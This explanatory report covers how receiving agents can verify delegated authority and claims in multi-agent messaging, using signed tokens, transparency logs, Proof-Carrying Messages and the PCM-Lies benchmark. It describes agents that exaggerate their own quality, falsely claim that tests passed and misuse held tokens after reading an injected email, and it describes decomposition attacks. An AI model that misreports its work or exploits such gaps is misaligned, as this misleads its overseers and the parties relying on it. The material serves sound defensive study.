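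A signed delegation token records a permission. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) gives a typical set of fields: the issuer's key, the recipient of the permission, the audience, the scope, the issue and expiry times, an identifier, and a fingerprint of the message, which binds the token to that one message.

An attested record is a signed statement about an event from a party other than the one that benefits from it. In Ghosh's tests, a typical message with evidence for one claim took up 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, and B could check it in about a millisecond. Running the signer separately from the agents and sending their tool calls through it adds more overhead.

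| Option | What it shows | Who could falsify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the text | Only that somebody wrote the tag | Anyone whose text reaches the prompt | A few words of the model's context |
| Structured metadata | What the sender reported, in a form that software can read | The sender, or a relay if nobody signs the message | A few hundred bytes and agreed definitions |
| Information-flow label kept by the runtime | Whether untrusted or private sources may have influenced the input | Whoever controls the runtime or decides how to label tool outputs | Blocked work when labels spread too far |
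| Signed delegation token | Who granted which permission, to whom and until when | Anyone with the issuer's key | Managing keys and expiry times |
| Attested record | That an independent party recorded an event | The party that recorded it, or whoever controls that party | A separate recording service |

For the refund, B would need the token to establish what Alice permitted and the attested record to establish that the tests passed. To find out whether an outsider's email may have prompted the request, the merchant would also need the runtime label.

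### When false labels do harm

A label that nobody verifies may be worse than no label. Prakash tested this on 15 tasks in which a model combined the opinions of three small models. The combining model received accurate labels, no labels, or misleading labels that gave one opinion a confidence of 0.99 and marked it as verified. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers from 1 to 10, and they averaged 7.65 with accurate labels, 7.85 with none and 6.85 with misleading ones.

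The data only weakly support Prakash's plausible conclusion that confidence scores do harm unless somebody verifies them. The paper gives no significance test for the one-point drop, and the grades varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.84 without labels and 2.66 with misleading ones. With 15 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference is √((1.84² + 2.66²)/15), or about 0.84, so the drop is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. A task-by-task comparison might be more sensitive. Accurate labels had no detectable benefit over no labels.

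A verification status in the label is just another self-report if the sender can set it. Prakash also takes the result as support for including one, although the misleading labels had a verification status and it was false.

Prakash reports that in a simulation of 100 unauthorised delegation attempts, LDP detected 96 and Google's A2A protocol detected 6. These results follow from which checks each protocol's specification includes, and no agent attacked a working system.

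Prakash's follow-up asks what happens when a router, the program that assigns tasks, relies on agents' descriptions of their own quality. The main experiment is also a simulation. Ten agents had true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their scores almost exactly, and three exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to claim the top scores in the pool. Over 100 tasks for each method, average output quality was:

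- 0.68 when the router chose at random;
- 0.55 when it chose the highest self-reported score;
- 0.95 when it chose the highest "attested" score.

The "attested" router in this simulation used each agent's true quality, with no attestation step, so 0.95 is what perfect attestation would achieve. The 0.55 follows from the set-up too, because a router that picks the agent with the highest claim will pick an exaggerator whenever exaggerators make the highest claims. Prakash varied the size of the pool, the share of dishonest agents and the amount of exaggeration in 36 combinations. Routing by self-report did worse than random choice in only 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of agents were dishonest and their exaggerations were medium or large.

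A small check used real models on 10 reasoning tasks. The candidates were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku limited to one or two sentences, which had the highest self-reported quality score. Answers averaged 9.30 out of 10 when the model was chosen at random. Routing by self-reported scores lowered the average to 8.90 because it always selected the limited Haiku. The attested router always selected Sonnet and averaged 9.30, the same as random choice. Sonnet also judged all the answers, including its own.

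These experiments concern the quality of work, and none tests a false claim of authority. As a simple precaution, B's software can still keep self-reported confidence out of the model's context, since the answers in the LDP test were no worse without it.

### Grading everyone who handled a claim

A receiver could also judge a claim by the track record of everyone who passed it on. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) takes this idea from hadith scholarship, in which Muslim scholars judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad. Each report carried its isnad, the chain of people who had transmitted it. A companion discipline, rijal, assessed how honest and accurate each of them was. Raja applies this method to claims that pass through several AI systems, and counts original sources, web scrapers, models and human contributors as "narrators".

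Each narrator receives one of four grades for each subject: reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. The subjects are graded separately because a model may be good at history and bad at physics. A new version of a model starts without a grade. As in rijal, a grade covers both precision (how often the narrator makes honest mistakes) and integrity (whether somebody can manipulate it into passing on falsehoods). Raja prefers categories to decimals because decimals suggest more exact knowledge than anybody has.

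A chain takes the grade of its lowest-graded narrator, and a chain with a missing step can't rank above weak. A separate check compares the claim with what the system already holds. In Raja's example, the claim that a photon's momentum is p = h/λ conflicts with a stored page that gives momentum as p = mv. The system sends the conflict to a person, who sees that both formulas are right and notes on each page whether its formula applies in quantum or classical physics.

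The weakest-link rule makes sense for steps that can only lose or damage information. If a scraper drops the word "not", a better model later in the chain can't know that it was there. But the rule gives a ceiling rather than an estimate. Let pᵢ be the probability that step i passes a claim on correctly. If the claim survives only when every step does so, then:

P(claim survives) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

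When five steps are each 95% accurate, the probability that all five are correct is at most 95%. If their errors are independent, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A rule based only on the worst step does not account for this accumulated error. Raja acknowledges the problem when one narrator appears twice in a chain, but the accompanying software does not yet lower the grade in that case.

The rule can also be too strict, because a model that knows physics may repair a garbled formula. But it may also replace a correct statement with a mistaken belief. Raja lets a model that rewrites content raise a chain's grade only as far as the model's own grade, and only when other evidence supports the repair. Independent chains that carry the same claim can also raise its grade. If each of two chains is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. But independence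 is hard to establish. Raja's software checks for shared narrators, model families and original sources, but it would miss two textbooks that repeat the same old mistake.

Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, after software had deliberately corrupted some of them. Four simulated narrators introduced faults at rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%. The system learned its grades by auditing a sample, and it correctly rejected the narrator with the 15% rate. It then quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through that narrator, though most of them were probably sound. Even if the other step in each chain had added faults at the highest rate of 18%, only about a third of the quarantined claims should have been faulty.

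The system also missed the worst narrator, because the audit sample contained too few of its claims to grade it, and the weakest-link rule can catch a bad narrator only if it has a bad grade. None of the claims the system served contained an injected fault, but it served only 4.8% of all claims, mainly because its content check returned no verdict on most sentences. Raja therefore calls the comparison with a simpler method inconclusive.

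A builder can still use the lowest grade among a claim's handlers as an upper limit on its reliability, as long as an ungraded handler counts as unknown rather than average. Permission needs a stricter rule, because agreement among independent chains can't validate a grant from someone who had no right to make it.

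## Checking delegated authority along a chain of agents

Alice might authorize agent A to refund order 81, and A might delegate the payment work to agent C, which then asks agent B for the refund. B has never dealt with Alice, so it needs records showing whether C's permission traces back to her and what limits Alice and A placed on it. Such a chain is checkable because of a rule called attenuation, under which each step of a delegation may narrow the authority it received but never widen it.

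### The receiver's procedure

B needs a signed record, or link, for each grant in the chain. It then makes five checks and refuses the refund if any of them fails:

1. B finds the root principal, the person who made the first grant, and looks up in the merchant's own records whether that person may approve refunds.
2. B verifies the signature on each link. It also confirms that whoever made each later grant had received the one before it, with permission to pass it on.
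3. B confirms that no link is broader than the one before it.
4. B compares the request with the scope of the last link, using the values in the tool call and not C's description of them.
5. B checks that no link has expired, that B is in the audience for the grant, and that the sender is the agent named in the last link.

The chain alone can't settle the first check, whether Alice had the authority she granted. If she packs boxes in the warehouse and lacks that authority, she can still sign a well-formed grant, and A can still narrow it correctly.

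Suppose Alice now lets A pass her permission on, which she did not do in Ghosh's version of the refund. At 10:00 she lets A refund up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. At 10:10 A lets C refund up to $150 on the same order for 30 minutes. The table shows what would happen to four requests from C.

| Request | Time | Alice's grant to A | A's grant to C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 on order 81 | 10:20 | Covers it | Covers it | B pays |
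| $180 on order 81 | 10:20 | Covers it | Limit is $150 | B refuses |
| $120 on order 81 | 10:50 | Covers it | Expired at 10:40 | B refuses |
| $120 on order 95 | 10:20 | Wrong order | Wrong order | B refuses |

The $180 request fails at the second link, although Alice's grant would cover it. C acts under A's grant, and A may have had a reason for the lower limit, such as a $50 restocking fee. If B checked only Alice's grant, an attacker who controlled C could collect the full $200. If C can justify $180, it can ask A or Alice for a new grant.

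To compare two grants, it helps to think of each as the set of requests it would allow. Let G₁ be Alice's grant and G₂ be A's. The narrowing check requires G₂ ⊆ G₁, and B accepts a request *x* only if

*x* ∈ G₁ ∩ G₂.

In a valid chain, this intersection is the last grant. For some pairs of grants, neither is narrower than the other. Permission to refund up to $150 on any order has a lower limit than Alice's grant, but it isn't narrower, because it also covers order 95. B would have to reject that link.

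Narrowing the grant at every link does not limit the total paid out. A could authorize C and another agent, D, to pay out up to $150 each. Each grant is narrower than Alice's, but together the two agents could pay out $300. C could also submit the $120 request twice. B's gate can prevent both only by keeping its own running total for Alice's grant.

### How tokens carry the limits

A capability token holds a permission together with its limits. Macaroons, which date from 2014, do this with a chain of keyed checksums. Suppose the merchant runs a permission service with a secret key K. When Alice approves the refund, the service creates a token with an identifier and three conditions, known as caveats: the order is 81, the amount is at most $200, and the time is before 11:00. It then computes:

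s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first caveat)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second caveat)

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, third caveat)

HMAC is a function whose result nobody can produce without the key. The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last checksum, s₃. To add the caveat "at most $150", A uses s₃ as the key for a new checksum, s₄, and passes on the token with s₄ in place of s₃. C can't remove that caveat without s₃, which it can't compute from s₄. B's gate has K, so it can recompute the whole chain and check every caveat. If A had instead added "at most $250", the old $200 caveat would still apply.

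Any gate that can verify a macaroon can also create one, because both tasks need K. This is a problem if B belongs to another company. Biscuit tokens avoid it with public-key signatures. The holder adds a block of limits and signs it with a private key that came with the token. The previous block contains the matching public key, so B can verify the chain starting from the issuer's public key, which can't be used to issue grants. Biscuit expresses the limits as rules in Datalog, a small logic language.

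By default, neither format records who added a limit. B can tell that the permission comes from the service's original grant, but not whether A or a thief passed it to C. To perform the second of the five checks, a builder must add the agents' names and signatures. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design that combines identity, narrowing limits and provenance in one token, using Biscuit for chains of several steps. Its reference implementations verified a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

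OAuth, the common standard for giving an application limited access to an account, instead handles chains through token exchange, defined in RFC 8693. An agent sends the token it holds to an authorization server and asks for a new one to use further along the chain. The server can reduce the new token's scope, shorten its lifetime and name the service that should accept it. The new token can also identify the user, the agent now acting for the user and the agents that acted earlier.

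Token exchange moves most of the checking from B to the server. B sees one token, signed by an issuer it trusts, and has to assume the issuer compared the new grant with the old one. The standard permits narrowing but doesn't enforce it. Receivers that follow the standard base access decisions only on the current actor and treat earlier actors as history. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short string such as "refunds", so the parties need an agreed format to express a limit such as "up to $150 on order 81".

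### What A2A and MCP let a receiver verify

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that agents use to assign tasks to one another. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes version 1.0 as the protocol's first stable specification and lists signed Agent Cards among its features. An Agent Card is a public file that describes an agent's provider, skills and login requirements. According to a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, a receiver verifies a card by converting it to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then checking the signature with the key identified in the card's signature header.

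A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of that key signed it. The header may give the key's web address, so an impostor could sign a false card and point to their own key. The receiver therefore needs an independent record of which keys belong to which provider. Signing is also optional. Since a card describes an agent that offers a service, it mostly helps C check B. Even if B reads C's card, the card can't show that Alice approved a refund.

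B identifies the caller from the credentials in each request. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that A2A 1.0 requires an authorization check on every operation. For example, an agent that lists tasks gets only the tasks it is allowed to see. But the protocol lets whoever builds the server set the rules for these checks, and it defines no chain of grants for B to verify.

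A2A gives B a way to request missing authority. B can mark the task as needing authorization, and C can then obtain approval or mark its own task the same way, which passes the request back towards Alice. The specification advises agents to receive the resulting credential through a separate secure channel, because a credential sent back through messages is exposed to every agent on the route. If agents do send it through messages, they should bind it to the requesting agent so that no other agent can use it.

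The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and its authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1. According to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), the revision of 28 July 2026 requires each token to name the server it is for, so a token for the merchant's calendar server won't work at its refund server. The server validates the token outside the model. But the rules do not require each delegation to be narrower than the one before, and they provide no record of a chain of delegation from one agent to another. A refund server that follows them can verify that C holds a valid token for that server, but not that A had limited C to $150.

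Many servers may not check delegated authority at all. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. The survey's researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Standards for checking whole delegation chains are still in progress. *AI-Auth* (2026), which covers authentication and authorization for AI agents, is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that may still change. OAuth 2.1 is also a draft. Tallam lists two main efforts on delegation. AIP is a proposal on the IETF side, and OIDC-A would extend the OpenID Connect login standard with agent identities and validation of delegation chains. Builders can use ideas from these drafts now but will probably have to change their code later.

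### What *Delegation Without Trust* found missing

Dantuluri and Sundi judge systems by whether an agent can exceed its delegated authority when an attacker controls everything its model outputs. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. They derive eight requirements from these threats. The table shows how far they think some existing standards meet four of the requirements. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and DPoP ties an OAuth token to a key that the client must prove it holds.

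| Standard | Traces authority to a human's grant | Lets each step only narrow it | Binds the token to its holder | Gives the token a short life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| SPIFFE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPoP | No | No | Yes | No |
| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

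The other four requirements are automatic key replacement, fast revocation, a tamper-evident log, and enforcement outside the model. No standard met all eight. Dantuluri and Sundi mainly complain that nobody has combined the pieces into a standard profile in which each delegation produces a narrower, short-lived token that is bound to the receiving agent and enforced by code outside the model.

These ratings are judgements about documents, and some contradict each other. One of the paper's tables lists MCP as partly supporting key replacement and revocation but having no audit log. Another lists it as supporting neither but having a partial audit log. Both list MCP as not enforcing narrowing.

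The paper also examines three frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a real LangGraph workflow with a scripted agent in place of a model, and the agent's calls outside its scope went through. They only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks met any of the eight requirements by default. The frameworks do not claim to be authorization systems, and developers can add the controls themselves. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit.

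To show that the pieces can fit together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. To delegate, an agent must request a new token with a narrower scope from the broker. The broker ties this token to the receiving agent's identity and later checks every tool call against it. In tests, the broker stopped all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. A decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

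In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary shared token could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker's token, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5. This difference follows from the set-up, which gave the two tokens those permissions. Still, it shows why attenuation matters more as a system grows, because each tool the merchant adds increases what a compromised sub-agent could do with the shared token but not with the narrow one.

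The claim to have blocked the confused deputy holds only for actions outside the delegated scope. Like any action gate, the broker can miss a bad choice among permitted actions, such as a $150 refund when the customer is owed $120. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet tested the broker inside the frameworks or with a live model, and they have not released its code. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

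In one test, the attack succeeded, as the researchers expected. An attacker who could present the victim agent's identity could also use its stolen token. Binding a token to its holder is therefore only as secure as the system that establishes the holder's identity.

### Holding a token and continuing a request

Suppose C also holds a token from Bruno for refunds on order 95. While working on order 81, C reads an email from that order's customer asking for a refund on order 95, and it sends B the request with Bruno's token. All five checks pass: Bruno may approve refunds, the signature is valid, the scope covers order 95, nothing has expired, and C is the right holder. But the customer has used C to obtain a payment unrelated to Alice's grant, much as Tymshare's user did with the compiler.

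Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, attributes this failure to checking only whether an agent holds a suitable token. Gallo would also require the agent to be continuing the request for which somebody issued it. Every step has to meet two conditions:

- step *i* + 1 is a genuine continuation of step *i*;
- Gᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Gᵢ, so the authority carried by the request never grows.

If G₀ is the authority at the origin, then Gₙ ⊆ … ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀, so no later step can use a permission that the original request lacked. C may keep Bruno's token but cannot use it for the order 81 request.

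A better token check can't replace the first condition. Each use of a permission can be written as (*o*, *r*, ℓ), where *o* is the operation, *r* is the resource and ℓ is the history that led to it. Refunding order 95 for Bruno's task and refunding it because of the other customer's email have the same *o* and *r* but different ℓ. A gate that ignores ℓ must approve both or refuse both, so it needs some information about the history to tell them apart.

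Gallo frames this as a three-way trade-off. A system cannot ignore a request's history, let agents hold authority from several sources, and be safe from confused deputies all at once. Forbidding agents to hold separate permissions would be impractical, since a payment service needs some of its own, so Gallo has the gate read the history.

Existing tokens can support part of this check. DPoP restricts who can present a token but does not establish which request led to its use. Anyone who holds a macaroon can use it for any request that satisfies its caveats. If the permission service adds a caveat such as "only for case 4417", and the gate knows which case each call belongs to, the macaroon won't work for other cases.

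The rule allows Alice to cause operations that she can't perform herself. For example, she can't move money between bank accounts, but she can be entitled to cause a refund, which the payment service may carry out using its own bank access. Somebody then has to define which bank transfers count as "refund order 81". Gallo takes this definition as given and acknowledges that an overly generous one would undermine the safety of the chain.

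*Proof-of-Continuity* also assumes that nobody can forge the evidence linking one step to the next, and it leaves the construction of that evidence to other work. Constructing it is the hard part with language models, because nobody can reliably trace which text in a context led to a given call. A builder can make this easier by giving each case its own model context and tokens, so that C never sees Bruno's token while it reads the email about order 81. The paper's formal model covers a single line of steps and leaves branches to later work, so it doesn't solve the problem of A granting $150 to each of two agents.

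A follow-up, Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, adds limits on who may continue a request. Alice might allow agents run by either the merchant or its payment provider. A could narrow this to the merchant's agents, and C could narrow it further to those that have passed an audit. None of them could add an outside contractor. A step is now valid only if it meets four conditions:

- it continues the previous step;
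- its authority is no broader;
- the agents on both sides satisfy the rule then in force;
- any new rule about who may continue is at least as strict as the old one.

The receiver tests the third condition when the request arrives, because the sender may not know which agent will pick up the work. Gallo builds these rules from "and" and "or" and avoids "not" wherever the gate depends on outside evidence. A missing record could let a contractor past a rule such as "not a contractor", but with a rule such as "an employee of the merchant" it can only keep somebody out.

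The follow-up also addresses a loophole that the first paper left open. C could present the order 95 refund as its own business and start a new request under Bruno's token. Hardy's compiler did something similar when it wrote to the billing file as if for its own record-keeping. Gallo's conditions govern only the steps inside a request, so preventing this also requires complete mediation and a system that attributes each effect to the request that actually caused it. The gate must also check the actual file or account it is about to change, since a harmless-looking name may refer to a different one.

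Neither paper reports an attack experiment, and Gallo concedes that the proof that authority only shrinks comes close to restating the definition. The papers are more useful for identifying what evidence is missing than for showing that it can be collected.

### When every permission is valid but the result is not

Tallam argues that even a perfect defence against prompt injection would leave the problem of authorization propagation, or keeping permissions correct while agents retrieve data, delegate work and combine results. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that might change a company's valuation. An orchestrator divides the work, a retrieval agent collects documents, and a synthesis agent writes the summary. The retrieval agent is allowed to read the main collection of deal documents but not a restricted workspace that contains a memo on one large liability.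 The system can give the analyst a summary that omits the memo, but it should not present that summary as complete.

Tallam divides the problem into three parts. The first, transitive delegation, concerns how much authority each agent receives. Most agents will have more access than they need if they all inherit the analyst's, but some may be unable to do the work if each uses only its own. Tallam wants limited grants that somebody can audit and revoke at any point, and treats the analyst's permission as necessary but not sufficient for what happens downstream.

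Aggregation inference occurs when agents combine documents that the analyst may read individually, and the result reveals something the analyst should not know. Tallam cites an attack that split legitimate requests into subtasks that were harmless on their own but together violated security policy. It succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios. The five checks offer little protection against this because they compare one request with one grant. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved. A system can record which sources contributed to a result and prohibit particular combinations, but someone has to identify those combinations in advance.

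A permission can end during a task, so the timing of the check matters. A check at the start is simple but misses such a change. A check at each access catches it but may leave the work half finished. A check before delivery keeps the result from reaching the wrong person but may waste the work already done.

Tallam derives seven requirements for any system that handles all this:

- Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions.
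- Every delegation is explicit, bounded and open to audit.
- The system checks authority each time an agent retrieves data.
- Rules can restrict which sources agents combine.
- One self-contained record covers the whole workflow.
- Somebody chooses when the system checks permissions, and does not leave it to a default.
- After a violation, the system can find every result that depended on it.

The procedure for the refund chain meets the second requirement. With signed names on each link, it also meets much of the first. It doesn't address combinations of sources or later results. None of the recent frameworks that Tallam reviewed meets all seven, and it is an open question whether a builder could combine them without creating new faults.

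Some evidence comes from three faults that Tallam reports in one company's production platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, a user's session failed to attach to a particular workspace, and the software silently gave the user a wider, global session instead. In another, the system reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace when the restriction had not taken effect. In the third, add-on agents could present valid credentials although nobody had verified the software they were running.

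Tallam concludes that all three left somebody with more authority than intended. The account supports this for the first two, but for the third it shows only that an unverified program could have run. The cases show that ordinary error handling can widen a permission without any agent asking for it, though three cases from one platform can't show how common such faults are. The engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail whenever the workspace restriction failed. B also needs to fail the request if it can't read a link in C's chain.

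## Checking a sender's claims about what happened

A valid chain of grants shows that A may refund order 81, but it doesn't verify A's claim that the refund tests passed. A's signature doesn't help, because A would sign a false or mistaken report with the same key. B therefore needs evidence from a recorder that A can't control.

### Logs, build records and receipts

Website certificates raise a similar problem. A browser trusts a certificate because a recognised company, called a certificate authority, signed it. If the authority mistakenly gives a stranger a certificate for a bank's domain, the signature is still valid. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates authorities issue. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, although the logs don't stop an authority from issuing them.

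Such a log is useful only if its operator can't quietly change old entries. The operator therefore arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function H. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. The operator hashes each entry *d*, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains:

leaf(*d*) = H(0 ‖ *d*)

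node(*x*, *y*) = H(1 ‖ *x* ‖ *y*)

The symbol ‖ joins pieces of data, and the 0 or 1 at the front prevents anyone from passing off a node as an entry. The operator signs the root.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry, without disclosing the others. Suppose a log has seven entries, d₀ to d₆, and B wants to confirm that d₃ is one of them. B needs only d₃ and three hashes: c, the hash of d₂; g, which covers d₀ and d₁; and l, which covers d₄ to d₆. B then computes:

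h = node(c, leaf(d₃))

k = node(g, h)

root = node(k, l)

If the result matches the signed root, d₃ is in the log. An altered d₃ would produce a different root. The proof grows slowly with the log, and for a million entries it needs only about 20 hashes. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still begins with all the entries of an earlier one.

An operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues therefore conclude that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

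Who writes the record also matters. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for recording how developers build software packages. At level 1 of SLSA's *Build* track, a record exists but is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform writes and signs the record. At level 3, the platform must also keep the signing key inaccessible to developer-defined build steps, so a malicious build script can't sign a false record of the build.

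*RFC 9943*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the idea of Certificate Transparency to signed statements about products in a supply chain. In its architecture, SCITT, a service checks who signed a statement, adds it to a log and issues a receipt with an inclusion proof. The service doesn't have to understand the statement. Birkholz and colleagues explain that this holds dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't stop them from making false statements. If A registered the statement "the refund tests passed", the receipt would prove that A had made it, but not that the tests had passed.

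### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), the protocol behind the refund example, uses the same kind of log as Certificate Transparency and separates the worker from the recorder as SLSA does. It adds rules for deciding whether a record supports a claim. The recorder is the signer, which holds all the keys and keeps the log. A message goes through five steps:

1. Before each tool call, A asks the signer for a decision. The signer allows the call, flags it, refuses it or asks a person, and it logs the decision.
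2. Either A or a separate service, called an executor, runs the call. If A runs it, A reports the result, and the signer logs this as the agent's own report. If an executor runs it, the executor reports to the signer over its own connection, and the signer logs an attested result.
3. A writes a message with its request and its claims, and attaches the log records that support each claim, with their inclusion proofs.
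4. The signer signs the whole message. It signs only in the name of the agent that is asking, and it sets the time and a one-time number itself.
5. B checks the signature, the proofs and the records against a copy of the signer's public key. B doesn't have to contact A or the signer.

Every record must come from A's current session and from the log whose key signed the message. Otherwise A could cite another agent's successful test as its own.

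The records don't have to reveal everything A did. The signer can log a fingerprint computed from a call's arguments and a random value, instead of the arguments themselves. If a claim depends on the arguments, A gives B the arguments and the random value, and B recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the logged one. The arguments of other calls stay hidden.

PCM supports only four types of claim. The table lists the evidence that proves each one.

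| Claim | Evidence that proves it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | An executor ran exactly this test command, and it succeeded | Whether the command ran any useful tests |
| A person approved a call | The person's answer, together with records of what the call was | Whether the approval covers the present request, unless B checks this too |
| The agent reached a host | A network monitor recorded a connection, or an executor's web request succeeded | What the host sent back |
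| The agent wrote a file | An executor wrote exactly this content to this path | Whether the file has changed since |

B's software gives each claim one of three results:

- **Proven:** the evidence is valid, and a record from somebody other than A shows what A claims.
- **Unproven:** A sent no evidence or only its own report, the evidence shows less than the claim, or the software can't tell whether a record matches.
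- **Failed:** the claim is malformed, the evidence is invalid, or A sent evidence and none of it supports the claim.

If A invents a test run and attaches no evidence, the claim is false, but it counts as unproven rather than failed. A claim can also fail because of what it states, without any evidence against it, even if it is true. For example, PCM rejects any claim that relies on the command `pytest || true`, because that command reports success whether or not the tests pass.

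The software then combines these results with its checks on the signature, the grants and the request. It rejects the message if any claim or check fails. If nothing fails, it returns "accept-unproven" when some claim, or one that this type of request requires, remains unproven, and otherwise accepts the message. A receiver can also choose a strict setting that rejects any message without proof of the required claims.

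Ghosh recommends running this software before the message reaches the model. The software would drop rejected messages and mark each remaining claim as proven or as the sender's word. B's model would then have these labels when planning its next step, but B still needs a rule outside the model about which claims a refund requires.

### The refund request under PCM

In Ghosh's demonstration, Alice first approves a grant that lets A refund up to $200 on order 81. The signer creates such a grant only after a named person approves its exact terms, and the grant can last no more than 24 hours. The approver can't be the person the agent is running for. If Alice allows A to delegate, both the signer and B check that the later grants only narrow hers. A holds no key, so it can't create a grant for itself.

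The table shows B's response to four messages from A.

| A's message | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $120 refund, with evidence of Alice's approval | Accept | The signature, the grant and the approval are all valid |
| The same request, plus a claim without evidence that the tests passed | Accept-unproven | B has only A's word about the tests |
| A message whose approval evidence has one altered hash | Reject | The hash doesn't match the record |
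| $500 refund, with evidence of Alice's approval | Reject | The amount is above Alice's $200 limit |

The $500 request fails because it is for 50,000 cents and the grant allows at most 20,000. Alice's approval is genuine, but it can't raise the limit. B's software compares the amounts before any model considers the request, so A can't change the result by explaining why this customer deserves more.

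A could have proven the claim in the second message by attaching an executor's record that the tests passed. The claim would have remained unproven if A had attached only its own record. If the attached record had come from the executor and shown a failure, the claim would have failed and B would have rejected the whole message, even though Alice had approved the refund.

In the same demonstration, A also asks the signer to sign a message in B's name, and the signer refuses.

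PCM also prevents anyone who captures A's $120 request from reusing it. B records each message's one-time number and refuses a repeat. By default, B also refuses messages more than five minutes old, and after a restart it refuses messages from before the restart. But A can request the same refund again by asking the signer for a new message with a new number. Alice's grant still covers that request, so B still needs the running total described earlier.

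### Matching an approval to the request

In the earlier cases, a harmless file read was named "refund-81-approved" and a $5 approval came with a $50 request. These cases required two separate fixes.

To catch a misleading name, PCM now requires three linked records. The first contains the signer's decision about the call, including which tool A wanted to use. The second contains the signer's question to Alice and identifies that decision. The third contains Alice's answer. B can see from these records that Alice approved a file read, whatever A called it.

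That wasn't enough for the $5 approval, because its three records are genuine and describe a real refund. At first, Ghosh left receivers to compare the approved amount with the requested one. In an early run of the benchmark, a receiver that relied on PCM's verdict accepted six false messages whose approval was for a smaller or different call.

The sender can now claim that the approval covers the current request. B's software accepts this claim only if Alice's approval created the grant attached to the message, or if she approved the same tool with identical arguments. An approval for 500 cents doesn't match a request for 5,000. If a type of request requires approval, only a claim that passes this check satisfies the requirement.

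Even if an approval must match a request's exact arguments, it can still match a request that nobody approved. If Alice approves a $120 refund on order 81, a second request for $120 on order 81 has the same arguments. Ghosh recommends either adding a unique request number, so that the approval matches only one refund, or using a grant with limits and an expiry time.

### Why every program must read a claim the same way

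Some programs treat a number with a leading zero as base 8, where 127 stands for 87, so they read the internet address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1. Apple's macOS ignores the zero and connects to 127.0.0.1, the computer itself. In the benchmark, an agent fetched 0127.0.0.1 on a Mac, and an early version of PCM accepted the claim that the agent had reached 87.0.0.1. The log record was genuine, but the agent had never contacted that address.

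PCM now accepts this kind of address only as four ordinary decimal numbers without leading zeros. If a claim depends on any other form, PCM marks it as unproven and gives instructions for resending it. Ghosh applies the same principle to web addresses in general, so an address that common programs interpret differently cannot prove a claim under either interpretation.

Disagreement between receivers is also a security problem. If two companies check the same message with different software, an attacker can look for the more lenient one, and an honest sender can't predict whether its message will pass. In an early draft of PCM, even the same software could give different answers, because the list of recognised tools came from the policy packages the operator had installed. Installing a new package could change the verdict on a message A had already sent. The protocol now fixes the list at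 54 tool names. Ghosh also published 187 test cases with expected results, so other developers can check whether their software interprets messages the same way.

### Results of the benchmark

Ghosh built the PCM-Lies benchmark to measure how often PCM accepts false messages. Its 926 messages come from real test runs, web requests and file writes on one computer, and from approvals given under test identities. The labels depend on what actually happened, not on any checker's verdict. Ghosh counts 712 messages as lies and divides them into 16 classes, including invented events, failed tests reported as successes, evidence from another agent's session, repeated messages, widened grants and misleadingly written addresses.

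Before the first run, Ghosh wrote down four predictions. Two of them failed.

| Prediction | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PCM accepts no lies | It accepted 10 of 712 | Failed |
| At least 99% of honest claims with independent evidence are proven | 76 of 78, or 97.4% | Failed |
| Every claim backed only by the agent's own report is unproven | 72 of 72 | Passed |
| Two separately written checkers agree on every message | 926 of 926 | Passed |

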